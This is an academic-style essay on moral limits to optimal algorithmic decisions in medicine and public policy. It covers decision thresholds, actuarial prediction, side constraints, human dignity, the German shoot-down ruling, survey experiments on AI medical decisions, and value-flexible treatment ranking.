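# Dignity, Moral Uncertainty and Human Judgement as Limits on Optimal Algorithmic Decisions in Medicine and Public Policy

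## What makes a recommendation optimal, and what can conflict with it

Hospitals, courts and public agencies use algorithms to predict what will happen to people and recommend what to do, such as whether to operate, whether to grant parole or which family to visit first. An algorithm here is any fixed, step-by-step rule for turning information into an answer, whether a computer or a clerk with a scoring sheet applies it. Its recommendation is optimal when, given a stated set of predictions, no other option is expected to do better on a stated objective. The objective is the quantity the designers chose to maximise or minimise, such as survival, cost or prediction error.

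A recommendation can be optimal by that definition and still face moral objections. Patients complain that a system treated them as mere cases. Critics of a welfare or policing tool argue that it continues an old injustice. Some recommendations rest on a value judgement that the affected person rejects. Yet departing from the algorithm also does harm, which in medicine can include deaths. Philosophers and lawyers also ask who should decide when people are unsure about morality as well as the facts.

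### From a prediction to an action

A surgeon treating a woman with an ovarian tumour must choose between a conservative operation and an advanced one, which is the right choice if the tumour is malignant. The ADNEX model, developed on data from 5,909 patients, uses information available before surgery to estimate the probability of malignancy. An estimate of 20%, for example, is not enough to recommend either operation. Someone must also set a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which to choose the advanced operation. The right threshold depends on how bad it would be to perform the conservative operation on a malignant tumour, and how bad it would be to perform the advanced one on a benign tumour.

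Pauker and Kassirer worked out the general answer in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. The doctor treats or does not treat, and the patient turns out to be ill or healthy, which makes four outcomes. Each gets a utility, a number for how good it is: U1 for an ill patient treated, U2 for a healthy patient treated, U3 for an ill patient left untreated, U4 for a healthy patient left untreated. The expected utilities of the two choices are then:

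treating: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

not treating: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Write B for the benefit of treating someone who is ill (U1 − U3) and H for the harm of treating someone who is healthy (U4 − U2). Treating comes out ahead whenever p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. At the threshold the two sides are equal, and solving for p gives

p* = H / (H + B)

If treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm and treating an ill person does 9 units of good, p* is 1/10, or 10%. The patient's 20% risk is above that, so the optimal recommendation is to treat. Among 100 such patients, the 20 who are ill gain 180 units in total and the 80 who are healthy lose 80, for a net gain of 100. At a risk of 5%, the gain is 45 and the loss is 95, so the optimal recommendation is not to treat.

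These are realistic numbers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, report that 10% is a commonly recommended threshold for advanced ovarian surgery. At that threshold, a surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a cancer patient needs. But in researchers' discussions with clinicians from several countries, the thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one at 5%, and three for every two at 40%. So the woman at 20% gets the advanced operation from one surgeon and the conservative operation from another, although both believe the same prediction and calculate correctly, only because they assign different values to B and H.

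The formula also assumes that the utilities do not change with the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when doctors define the disease by the very event they want to prevent, as with a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. The clot then counts twice, once in the probability and once in the utilities. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of the event must be to justify treatment. The threshold becomes the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of a clot is above 2.5%.

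### Why statistical rules deserve a hearing

A doctor could estimate the first input, p, from experience, but the case for using a formula instead is older than the computer. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the score with two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep parole, they were right about 85% and 80% of the time, compared with about 86% for the score. When they predicted a violation, they were right about 30% and 51% of the time, compared with about 51% for the score. Unlike the score, which had to classify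 everyone, the psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain".

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected this and about a dozen other studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared experts combining information in their heads with rules based on past frequencies, where both had the same data and a short list of possible outcomes to predict. The rules were seldom worse and often better. Later reviews found similar results. In 136 comparisons gathered by Grove and colleagues (2000), the mechanical method was clearly better than clinicians in 46%, about level in 48% and clearly worse in roughly 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed predictions by mental health practitioners. In their strictest set of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician, with accuracy 13% higher overall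 for the statistical method. Statistical rules are usually at least as accurate as experts, though the claim some enthusiasts make that they are never worse is too strong.

The psychologist Gordon Allport raised an early objection of principle in 1942. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from that group has an 80% chance of doing so, since the causes at work in one life are personal. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered ten years later that if every patient is unique, the doctor's experience of earlier patients is no guide either. Hill's reply seems right, but it shows only that clinicians generalise too, not that they have nothing to add.

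Meehl's own example of what they might add is the broken leg. A table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday the professor has a broken leg, the table has no column for legs, and anyone who knows about the leg should drop the forecast to nearly zero. Meehl accepted this, and then asked how often clinicians who believe they have spotted a broken leg are right. That is itself a matter of counting: "we can check up on him actuarially". Where there are only two possible predictions, a clinician who contradicts the rule is right exactly when the rule is wrong, so these departures raise accuracy only if more than half of them succeed. (Whether modern overrides pass that sort of test is an empirical matter for later.)

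Recht thinks that much of the rule's advantage comes from the way the contest is scored. A predictor who uses only recorded data must make the same prediction for everyone whose data are identical. If people judge predictions by their average score, the score for such a group depends only on the prediction and on q, the share of the group to whom the event happened. The best prediction is therefore a function of q, which is a statistic, whatever the scoring method. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), the best forecast is q itself. If 70 people in a group of 100 reoffend, a forecast of 0.7 for each has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.25. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure already fixes the best procedure, so statistical rules win "almost by definition".

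This takes less away from Meehl than it may seem. The proof concerns an ideal predictor who already knows q. A real rule has to estimate q from past cases, and Recht lists the ways that goes wrong, including too few informative data, missing records and populations that change faster than anyone updates the rule. An experienced clinician might have estimated q just as well, and the many ties in the reviews suggest that some did, so we did learn something from the studies. Scoring forecasters by their average is also not arbitrary from the patient's point of view, because someone who knows nothing about their own case beyond what is in the record has good reason to want the forecaster with the better average.

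Recht's argument is stronger on what the score leaves out. Doctors and judges often weigh benefits that nobody recorded, and the people affected by their decisions care more about their own outcome than about the average. The evidence since Burgess is about p. It does not support any particular B or H, and it cannot show that B and H are the only things that matter.

### Three different complaints about an optimal output

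Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026) extends the point to public policy. According to Kun's (2026) largely sympathetic review, Recht thinks optimisation suits a problem when the measure of success is unambiguous, measurable and stable over time; the people with a stake agree that a mathematical solution is good enough; and someone can write the problem down as an optimisation. Kun's main criticism is that computers have little to do with the failures in the book, since pencil and paper could have produced nearly all of them. That seems correct. Burgess's points and the 1975 threshold need no machine, and a moral objection to them would apply equally to a printed guideline.

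One complaint is that the system optimises the wrong quantity. Developers sometimes pick a threshold by maximising the Youden index, which is the share of ill people the model flags plus the share of healthy people it does not flag, minus one. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this treats the two shares as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence of the disease. In the ADNEX test group of 894 women, the prevalence was 49%. A threshold of 49% implies that missing a cancer is hardly worse than an unnecessary advanced operation. A woman with a 45% chance of cancer would then get the conservative operation, whereas every threshold in the clinicians' range would give her the advanced one. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza and Jurman, 2026) lists optimising around clinically irrelevant thresholds among the field's usual faults.

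A model can have this problem and still score well on accuracy. In the same test, ADNEX gave a higher probability to a random woman with cancer than to a random woman without it 91% of the time. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that figure unchanged, but no woman's estimate would exceed 1% and the model would recommend advanced surgery for nobody. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that even a model whose probabilities match what happens can do harm, because predictions can be self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold treatment from people with a poor forecast, those people do badly and the forecast looks accurate.

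In each of these cases, the output is optimal for an objective that nobody should have chosen. The remedy is a better objective, so ethics does not conflict with optimality. The same is true, at least in principle, when the objective is a misleading proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

Another complaint is that the system uses values the affected person does not share. Suppose that the woman at 20% dreads the consequences of the advanced operation and puts B at only one and a half times H. Her threshold is then 40%, so the conservative operation is optimal for her. Here, too, one can often recalculate with her values. But someone must still decide whose B and H should count, which is hard when one policy has to cover many people who disagree. Bultheel (2026), reviewing Recht's *The Irrational Decision*, takes from its last chapter the point that there is nothing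 definite to optimise when people cannot agree on a single goal or cannot quantify it.

Correcting a system's inputs does not answer the objection that it reaches a good total by treating people impermissibly. Suppose a hospital could test a promising sepsis drug by secretly enrolling patients. It expects to save 12 lives that way, but 8 if it asks for consent, because some patients will refuse. Even if the predictions are sound and everyone values survival in the same way, many people would say that the hospital must ask. If they are right, the duty to ask really does conflict with saving the most lives, and when the hospital respects consent, four fewer are saved in expectation.

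### A constraint is not a large weight

An engineer might propose to handle the sepsis case by adding a penalty for deception, so that secret enrolment counts as a loss of 5 lives. The secret trial then scores 7, the open trial scores 8, and the system recommends asking. But if the secret trial would save 20 lives, it scores 15 and the system recommends it instead. A large enough benefit will outweigh any finite penalty.

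A side constraint, by contrast, is a moral limit on permissible actions that people do not trade against benefits, at least in ordinary cases. Robert Nozick named the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The hospital first rules out the options that wrong someone and then picks the best of the rest. It asks for consent regardless of whether the secret trial would save 12 lives or 20. Maximising a quantity within fixed limits is a standard kind of optimisation, so one can still speak of the optimal permissible option.

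Many who accept side constraints allow them to be broken to prevent a catastrophe, but a constraint that gives way when a thousand lives are at stake still differs from a weight of a thousand lives. The two may recommend the same thing when only one violation is in question, but they can disagree when one violation would prevent others. If a doctor could stop two colleagues from each deceiving a patient by personally deceiving one patient, a weight on deception would favour doing so because it would mean fewer deceptions overall. A constraint would forbid it, because it limits what the doctor may do, whatever the total number of deceptions.

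Constraints are also hard to apply under risk, because almost any policy has some small chance of wronging someone. If a designer codes a constraint as an infinite penalty, even a one-in-a-million chance of violating it outweighs every benefit, and the system can recommend hardly anything. Someone has to decide how probable a violation must be before the constraint applies, which looks a lot like setting a threshold.

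The main ethical theories disagree about whether there are any side constraints. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, so they treat all three complaints as complaints about the objective. If secret trials destroy trust in hospitals, the forecast should include that, and if deception is bad in itself, it should be counted among the outcomes and given a weight. Once the objective is complete, consequentialists see no conflict between the optimal option and the right one, though some would have hospitals follow a strict rule about consent because case-by-case calculation goes wrong too often.

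Kantians treat the third complaint as central. Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and the secretly enrolled patient, who had no chance to share in the trial's purpose, is a clear example. Kantians also take the complaint about values more seriously than a consequentialist has to, because they think it is wrong to overrule a competent adult's own aims even when doing so makes that adult better off. They would regard optimising the wrong quantity as negligence in most cases.

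Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action, and they compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. This can conflict with the threshold formula. In the earlier example of 100 patients at 5% risk, with B at 9 and H at 1, the formula favours withholding treatment because 95 small harms outweigh 5 large benefits. But no healthy person would lose more than 1 unit if treated, while each ill person would lose 9 if untreated, so a contractualist who compares objections by how things turn out would seem bound to treat everybody. A contractualist who compares them beforehand, when each patient faces the same 5% risk, would reach the same answer as the formula, since each patient does better in expectation without treatment. Contractualists disagree about which comparison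 is right.

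## Dignity as a limit on how people may be treated

Many people would say that a hospital violates its patients' dignity if it secretly enrols them in a sepsis trial. Intrinsic dignity, one of the word's two main meanings, is the equal worth that every person has simply as a person. Immanuel Kant contrasted it with price, since we can swap a thing that has a price for something of equal value but cannot swap one person for another without loss. He concluded that we must treat people "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is important because patients do surgeons no wrong by using them as a means to get well.

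*Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) sets out two consent tests, which philosophers have drawn from Kant, for when using a person becomes merely using them. Christine Korsgaard asks whether the person is in a position to consent. Someone who is coerced or deceived is not, because they had no chance to choose the end they are serving. Peter Schaber asks whether the person could reasonably consent, meaning that they would have a reason to. The secret trial clearly fails Korsgaard's test but may not fail Schaber's, since a patient with sepsis may have an excellent reason to accept a promising drug. Schaber can still object to the deception, but on the ground that it denies patients an essential decision about their own lives.

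Status dignity is standing in the eyes of oneself or others, and it can rise and fall. The philosopher Suzy Killmister, whose account Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026), in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, apply to mental health software, describes a personal and a social kind. People have personal dignity when they live up to standards they hold themselves to, and a nursing-home resident can lose it if the carers do not help with basic decorum. Social dignity comes from meeting the standards of a community, and someone who circulates photographs of a drunk neighbour damages it. (Confusingly, Killmister uses the label "status dignity" for something else, the respectful treatment that members of a category can demand, as patients can demand confidentiality.)

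*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) points out that it makes little sense to say an algorithm destroys someone's intrinsic dignity, because nobody can lose it. The paper suggests that critics who say this usually mean that someone treated a person as if they had none. An algorithm can lower a person's status dignity, but a critic who claims this should be able to specify the harm.

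### The passengers on the hijacked aircraft

In a well-known case that did not involve an algorithm, a court put dignity ahead of the number of lives saved. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over the banks of Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. But this happened little more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Germany passed an Aviation Security Act. One provision let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone would use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Only the defence minister, or a minister standing in, could give the order.

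Suppose that hijackers are flying a plane with 100 passengers towards a stadium with 10,000 people in it, and let p be the probability that they will hit it. Not counting the hijackers, shooting the plane down kills 100 people, while holding fire leads to 10,100 × p expected deaths. If the objective is to minimise deaths, the optimal recommendation is to shoot whenever p is above about 1%. When p is close to 1, being shot down takes only a few minutes of life from the passengers.

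Six people who often flew challenged the provision, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, partly because the federal parliament had no power to authorise military weapons in a disaster. That ground would have been enough, but the court also ruled on dignity. It held that a statute may limit the right to life but may not make a person a mere object of the state, and that dignity does not depend on how long someone is likely to live. Shooting down innocent passengers to rescue others would treat them as such objects, so it is forbidden even when p is 1. The court had no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers, who are responsible for the danger. The court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, called the protection of dignity "strict", according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down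 Hijacked Planes* (2006). This is a side constraint in the full sense, and in the stadium example following it could lead to 10,000 deaths. The court accepted that the state must also protect people on the ground, but only by permissible means.

The state would not obviously be using the passengers as a means, because shooting down the plane would work just as well if it carried none. In the secret sepsis trial, by contrast, researchers could learn nothing without the patients. Someone who reads Kant's ban narrowly might therefore classify the passengers' deaths as a terrible side effect and permit the order in extreme cases. Schaber's test may point the same way, since a passenger who is certain to die within minutes could have a reason to agree, although the court refused to presume that people who board a plane consent to being shot down. So the principle the court relied on, which German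 lawyers call the object formula, is wider than the ban on using people merely as means, because it also rules out disposing of innocent people's lives as though they no longer counted.

Most algorithmic recommendations are very different from this. A hospital that gives its only kidney to one patient does not attack the others on the list, so the judgment does not settle such cases. German lawyers argue about how far it applies to triage. The court was thinking of a human decision-maker, but its objection would have been the same if the minister had used software to estimate p.

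### What it takes to breach dignity

To apply dignity to a parole score or a benefits system, we need requirements that a particular decision could fail. One is that a person must not be treated as a mere object. Orwat reports that the German court has made this more precise by asking whether a treatment fundamentally calls into question the person's standing as a subject, someone with value for their own sake. Analysing a person's data does not by itself call that standing into question. The lawyers Mario Martini and David Nink, whom Orwat cites, argue that an automated procedure does so only when it imposes adverse consequences on people without letting them defend themselves appropriately.

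A clearer breach would be an algorithm that experiments on patients without their knowledge. Some software for choosing treatments keeps learning while in use, and to do so it sometimes assigns a patient the option with the worse expected result. This is an ordinary trial if the patients have agreed to take part, but if nobody has told them, the hospital is using them for the benefit of later patients, and the breach is the same as when doctors secretly enrol people in a trial. Orwat doubts that clicking "I agree" does much to fix this, because people often have no real alternative, cannot follow the legal text and cannot foresee what others will later infer from their data.

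With humiliation, however, people may be more dangerous than machines. On one family of theories, discrimination is wrong because the person discriminating judges someone to be worth less. A clerk can make that judgement, but a scoring formula can't. On Deborah Hellman's theory, which Orwat also discusses, the wrong lies in what a practice expresses, so a system can degrade people even if nobody involved despises them. Orwat cites two welfare scandals as examples, the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI and the Australian debt-recovery scheme Robodebt. Robodebt used averaged income to infer that people on benefits had been overpaid, and left them to prove otherwise. Officials doing the same calculations by hand could have humiliated people in the same way, but fewer of them.

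A machine can also spare someone humiliation. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren point out that some people find it demeaning to tell a therapist about their mental state and might tell a program instead. That works only if the information stays private. They cite a study of 578 mental health apps, 44% of which shared users' health information with third parties.

Then there is the requirement to let the person be heard. Orwat describes a procedure with three parts: the authority tells people that it has made an automated decision, explains the main reasons if they ask, and lets them put their side in order to get a review. A system breaches the requirement if it cuts off someone's benefit and offers no way to submit the payslip that would prove it wrong. An official who decides from the file and never answers letters does the same. Doctors can do it face to face. A heart patient interviewed for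 *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* recalled a cardiologist saying that, with an implanted defibrillator, there was no more need to worry. That was not how the patient felt, and the patient asked for a different cardiologist. (Whether a person must do the listening is a separate question, and so are the legal rights to human review.)

Finally, dignity seems to require that a decision-maker consider each person as an individual. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson sets two conditions for doing so. The decision-maker must give appropriate weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how the person has used their autonomy to shape their life. And when judging what the person is likely to choose, the decision-maker must not disparage their capacity to choose otherwise. A parole score would fail the first condition if it counted a prisoner's neighbourhood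 but left out a training course the prisoner had completed, even though the certificate was in the file, and a parole board that did the same would fail it too.

### Treated as a statistic

Orwat goes further than Eidelson and holds that generalisation, whether by people or machines, is ethically problematic in itself because group information then works like a prejudice about the individual. What developers call a prediction assigns a person to a category whose earlier members had certain outcomes, and often that person was not even in the data. Orwat's example is an airline that uses age as a proxy for the ability to fly instead of examining each pilot individually.

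But an examination also relies on generalising. An examiner who passes a pilot after an hour in a simulator relies on how well earlier pilots with similar results went on to fly. As Bradford Hill said, a doctor's experience is experience of other patients. If generalising were wrong in itself, no decision about anyone could be justified, so the complaint must be narrower.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 pilots are over the age limit and 50 of them are unfit to fly. A strict age limit grounds all of them, including the 950 who are fit. A simulator test that wrongly fails 4% of fit pilots and wrongly passes 10% of unfit ones would ground only 38 fit pilots, but would let 5 unfit pilots fly. The test is still a statistical instrument, but it uses better information, and most of the pilots would rather take it than be grounded by age. It requires 1,000 tests and carries whatever risk the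 5 unfit pilots bring. A designer can include all of this in the objective, and the argument so far has not relied on dignity.

Even if the test were no more accurate than the age limit, it would have another advantage. Pilots can practise for the test but cannot change their age, so with the test, what happens to them depends partly on what they do. This is close to what Eidelson's first condition protects. The test also gives pilots who fail a reason they can understand and dispute. Orwat cites Tal Zarsky's argument that respect for dignity requires showing people a cause and not only a correlation. That seems too strong for medicine, where doctors act on correlations whose causes nobody knows, but it is reasonable when an authority penalises someone.

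An algorithm can treat people as individuals to the extent that it uses evidence about their own conduct, and a human who applies a rule of thumb can fail to do so. In practice, human decision-makers may have an advantage because they can notice a relevant fact that the algorithm's inputs leave out, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Individual consideration also reduces privacy. The more information a system has about what someone has done, the better it can meet Eidelson's standard, but the closer it comes to cataloguing that person's entire personality, which the German court forbade the state to do in 1969. Orwat recognises the dilemma and would resolve it by giving people control over their own profiles. That helps with the information they choose to add, but they can also leave out unfavourable information, and the agency will then have to rely on generalisations for whatever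 is missing.

### Whether the word adds anything

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote in 2003 that dignity is "a useless concept" that medical ethics could drop without loss of content. Rueda and colleagues make a similar criticism of writing on AI. The EU's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it, and writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Rueda and colleagues think the term often works as a slogan that stops discussion, and often stands in for more concrete reasons, such as equality, autonomy, non-discrimination or avoiding harm. They would prefer people to give those reasons directly.

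The hijacked plane is a test case for this substitution. Avoiding harm favours shooting it down, and so does equality, if that means counting every life once. The hijackers have already taken away the passengers' autonomy. None of these principles gives the court's answer, which follows instead from the rule that the state may not dispose of innocent people's lives to save others. That rule can be stated without the word "dignity". Macklin therefore seems right that we could do without the word, but the more familiar principles do not cover everything that people use it for. The word is also unnecessary when applying the four requirements above, since a critic who has not said which one a system breached has probably not made an argument yet, and one who has does not need the word.

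Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that writers can easily make the term precise, and should specify which kind of dignity they mean and whether they are concerned with what designers intend or what users experience. Researchers already have survey scales for measuring that experience. The paper also rejects replacing dignity with autonomy or equality. It compares dignity to socioeconomic status, which is made up of income, education and occupation but cannot be replaced by any one of them. Green, in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, adds that a complex idea should be clarified rather than abandoned, and that dignity serves a political purpose as a foundation of human rights law. Green would want to see a tested replacement before anyone removes it. This is a fair point about treaties, but it does not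 help a hospital decide what its software may do.

Lamberton and colleagues show that one can measure whether people feel respected, but their version of dignity differs from the court's. They accept that in some uses it may rank below scientific discovery or efficiency. If other goals can outrank dignity, it is one more weight in the objective rather than a side constraint. That may be the right way to handle status dignity, since a better diagnosis is surely worth small embarrassments, but it gives up what made intrinsic dignity a limit.

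### What the experiments measured

Social dignity depends on a person's social standing, which partly consists of what others think. If most people in a community regard some treatment as degrading, that largely makes it so. The victim's own attitude matters less. In Killmister's example, someone shares naked pictures of a cognitively impaired person. The person may not mind, but the pictures violate their social dignity because they show them breaking the community's norms. Intrinsic dignity does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a patient's happiness or unhappiness does not prove whether a hospital respected it.

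Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, tested how much it matters whether a human or an AI makes a medical decision. They recruited 743 North American adults online, dropped 265 who failed attention checks, and asked the remaining 478 to imagine themselves as the patient in two or three of 20 short scenarios, which gave 1,191 responses. In some scenarios the patient had symptoms of an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer, and did or did not receive the diagnosis. In others the patient needed a kidney or a ventilator, and did or did not get it. The decider was either a healthcare professional or an "AI healthcare app", working from the same information. On two scales from 1 to 5, respondents rated how far the decider had treated them with dignity and respect, and how far it had dehumanised them, for instance by treating them as an object.

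| Outcome | Dignified treatment, human | Dignified treatment, AI | Dehumanisation, human | Dehumanisation, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

When someone needed a kidney or a ventilator, a refusal lowered the rating for dignified treatment by 0.49 points if a human decided and 0.57 if the AI did, or about half a standard deviation. Replacing the human with the AI lowered it by only 0.18 or 0.26 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. For diagnosis, replacing the human with the AI lowered the rating by a statistically significant 0.30 to 0.41 points, while the outcome made no significant difference. The AI's decisions were rated more dehumanising in every comparison,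 by about half to three quarters of a standard deviation. But the eight combinations of decider, outcome and type of decision together explained only about 7% of the variation in dignified treatment and 12% in dehumanisation.

The diagnostic results need some caution. Formosa and colleagues counted a diagnosis, even of skin cancer, as the good outcome because it explained the symptoms, but some respondents were glad not to have the disease. Their reactions could offset those of respondents who preferred a diagnosis, making the outcome look less important than it was.

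The effect of a refusal is the most useful finding for ethics, because the procedure was identical and only the outcome changed. If feeling undignified proved a breach of dignity, every fair system for allocating kidneys would breach the dignity of everyone who did not get one. Some respondents recognised this and wrote that a refusal was fair because the criteria applied to everybody. Respondents complained about being treated as a number by human decision-makers as well as by machines. One wrote "Because I was treated as a number in an equation" about a human who had refused a patient. Another, also responding to a human's decision, described being "a number to die so others can live", which is very nearly the German court's objection.

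People can also prefer a human and still accept a machine. In the survey of about 170 people reported in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, 69.2% found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable and 82.0% thought AI was likely to be less biased than humans.

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, tried to separate objections to the machine from objections to the calculation. They ran a series of online experiments, set mainly in American health insurance. In the first, 707 people rated how likely a human employee and an algorithm were to decide by maximising a measured outcome, and rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. In the second, 706 people imagined that their insurer would give one of seven decisions to an algorithm. They were more inclined to switch insurers the more they saw the decision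 as a moral one (a correlation of 0.42), and the less acceptable they found maximising (0.41). The average intention to switch was 1.81 out of 5 when the algorithm chose who received advertisements, and 3.38 when it chose which prescriptions to cover.

The last experiment used the prescription decision and 1,605 people. Some read that a new employee would make it and others that an algorithm would, and half of each group also read that the company would train the decider to maximise. Among those who passed the comprehension checks, the average intention to switch was:

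- 2.10 for the employee and 2.66 for the employee trained to maximise
- 2.91 for the algorithm and 3.08 for the algorithm trained to maximise

Training raised the figure by 0.56 for the human and by 0.17 for the algorithm, presumably because people assume that algorithms maximise anyway. The gap between human and algorithm fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so roughly half of the extra objection to the algorithm disappeared once both deciders maximised. The other half fits research in which people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones even when the advice was identical, as described in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025).

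Dietvorst and Bartels interpret the results as resistance to consequentialism. That is possible, but their respondents were judging an insurance company that said it would maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes" without saying which. Anyone who guessed that these included profit had a good reason to leave, but that reason was an objection to what the company maximised rather than to maximising itself. Interviewees in *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care and Macro-, Meso-, and Micro-Level Determinants* similarly traced dehumanisation to systems that hospitals buy to cut costs. A better test would be to name an objective that nearly everyone shares, such as patients' survival, and ask whether people still object when a doctor maximises it. Even if they did, that would not show that consequentialism is false, because a moral theory's popularity does not establish whether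 it is true. Experts also disagree. In a survey of 73 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, which Dietvorst and Bartels reanalysed, 27% endorsed utilitarianism, 37% deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 22% virtue ethics.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tested a more specific explanation called uniqueness neglect, in which patients worry that a machine will overlook what is special about their case. Across several experiments, people were less likely to use care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. The resistance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unusual. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out that greater accuracy could compensate for it, and that people preferred the automated provider when they knew it outperformed the human.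 The resistance therefore looks more like a worry about p, that the machine's estimate will be wrong for them in particular, than like a side constraint. That worry is reasonable, and good evidence can resolve it.

In the later experiments, Longoni and colleagues found that uniqueness neglect no longer put people off when the care was described as personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when the machine only supported a doctor's decision. Participants in *Community perspectives on health AI* likewise wanted AI to assist, with clinicians and patients making the decisions. A hospital could easily exploit this by calling the same output "personalised" or having a doctor sign it unread. Patients might well stop worrying, even though nobody had considered their case any more carefully.

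## When a patient values outcomes differently from the model

In the earlier example, the benefit was 9 and the harm was 1, so the decision threshold was 10% and the optimal recommendation for a patient at 20% risk was to treat. Suppose the patient agrees that the benefit is 9 but counts the harm of unnecessary treatment as 4. The threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 9), or about 31%. At 20% risk, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the expected harm is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the same prediction now supports not treating. (If the side effects are just as bad for someone who is ill, the benefit also falls from 9 to 6, and the threshold is 40%.) This patient can accept every statistic the doctor quotes and still refuse treatment. The refusal corrects the objective by replacing someone else's estimate of the harm with the patient's own.

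Some differences in values do not change the answer. A patient who counted the harm as 2 would have a threshold of about 18%, so at 20% risk they should still have the treatment.

A ranked list of treatments can contain the same kind of value judgement even if it shows no threshold. Suppose that a strong chemotherapy leaves 60 patients in 100 free of disease after five years and a milder one leaves 55, but the strong one also causes permanent hand numbness in 30 of the 100. Sorting by disease-free survival puts the strong drug first. All three figures may be correct, but whoever chose to sort the list that way gave numbness no weight. A pianist might reasonably prefer the milder drug, and so might many other patients.

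### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold a system, Watson for Oncology, that ranked cancer treatments in this way. Its engineers developed it with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, describes how Watson extracted details such as age, cancer stage and other illnesses from the patient's record and prompted the doctor to check them. Watson then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (to consider) or red (not recommended), ranked by statistics on disease-free survival. Doctors could also look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

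McDougall (2019) argued in *Computer knows best?* that medicine risks returning to paternalism when a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden. In shared decision-making, the doctor contributes the evidence and the patient contributes the values, but a system that ranks the options in advance has already made some of the patient's value judgements. McDougall proposed making such systems value-flexible rather than avoiding them, so that they respond to each patient's values and goals and prompt doctor and patient to discuss them. In the chemotherapy example, the patient would indicate how much numbness matters before the system ranked anything.

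The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall confused AI with machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data), overlooked how machine learning could personalise medicine by using far more data, and failed to distinguish advice from decisions. The first point does little to weaken her argument, because a printed guideline sorted by survival would have the same fault. The second is true of predictions, but more data on tumours will not show how a patient feels about numb hands. The third is the strongest, since a doctor and patient who use Watson can still choose an option further down the list. But Di Nucci and colleagues point out that Watson supports doctors by producing its own ranking, and that doctors could give that ranking anything from very little influence to full control. A patient also cannot choose an option that a busy doctor never mentions.

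How much Watson influenced patients is partly an empirical question, and Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to measure it. Researchers who study patient decision aids, such as leaflets that help people compare treatments, already measure value-congruence, which is how well patients' choices match their stated values. A trial could compare value-congruence with and without Watson. Researchers would need to ask patients about their values before showing them the ranking, because people may adjust their stated values to fit the option they have just accepted.

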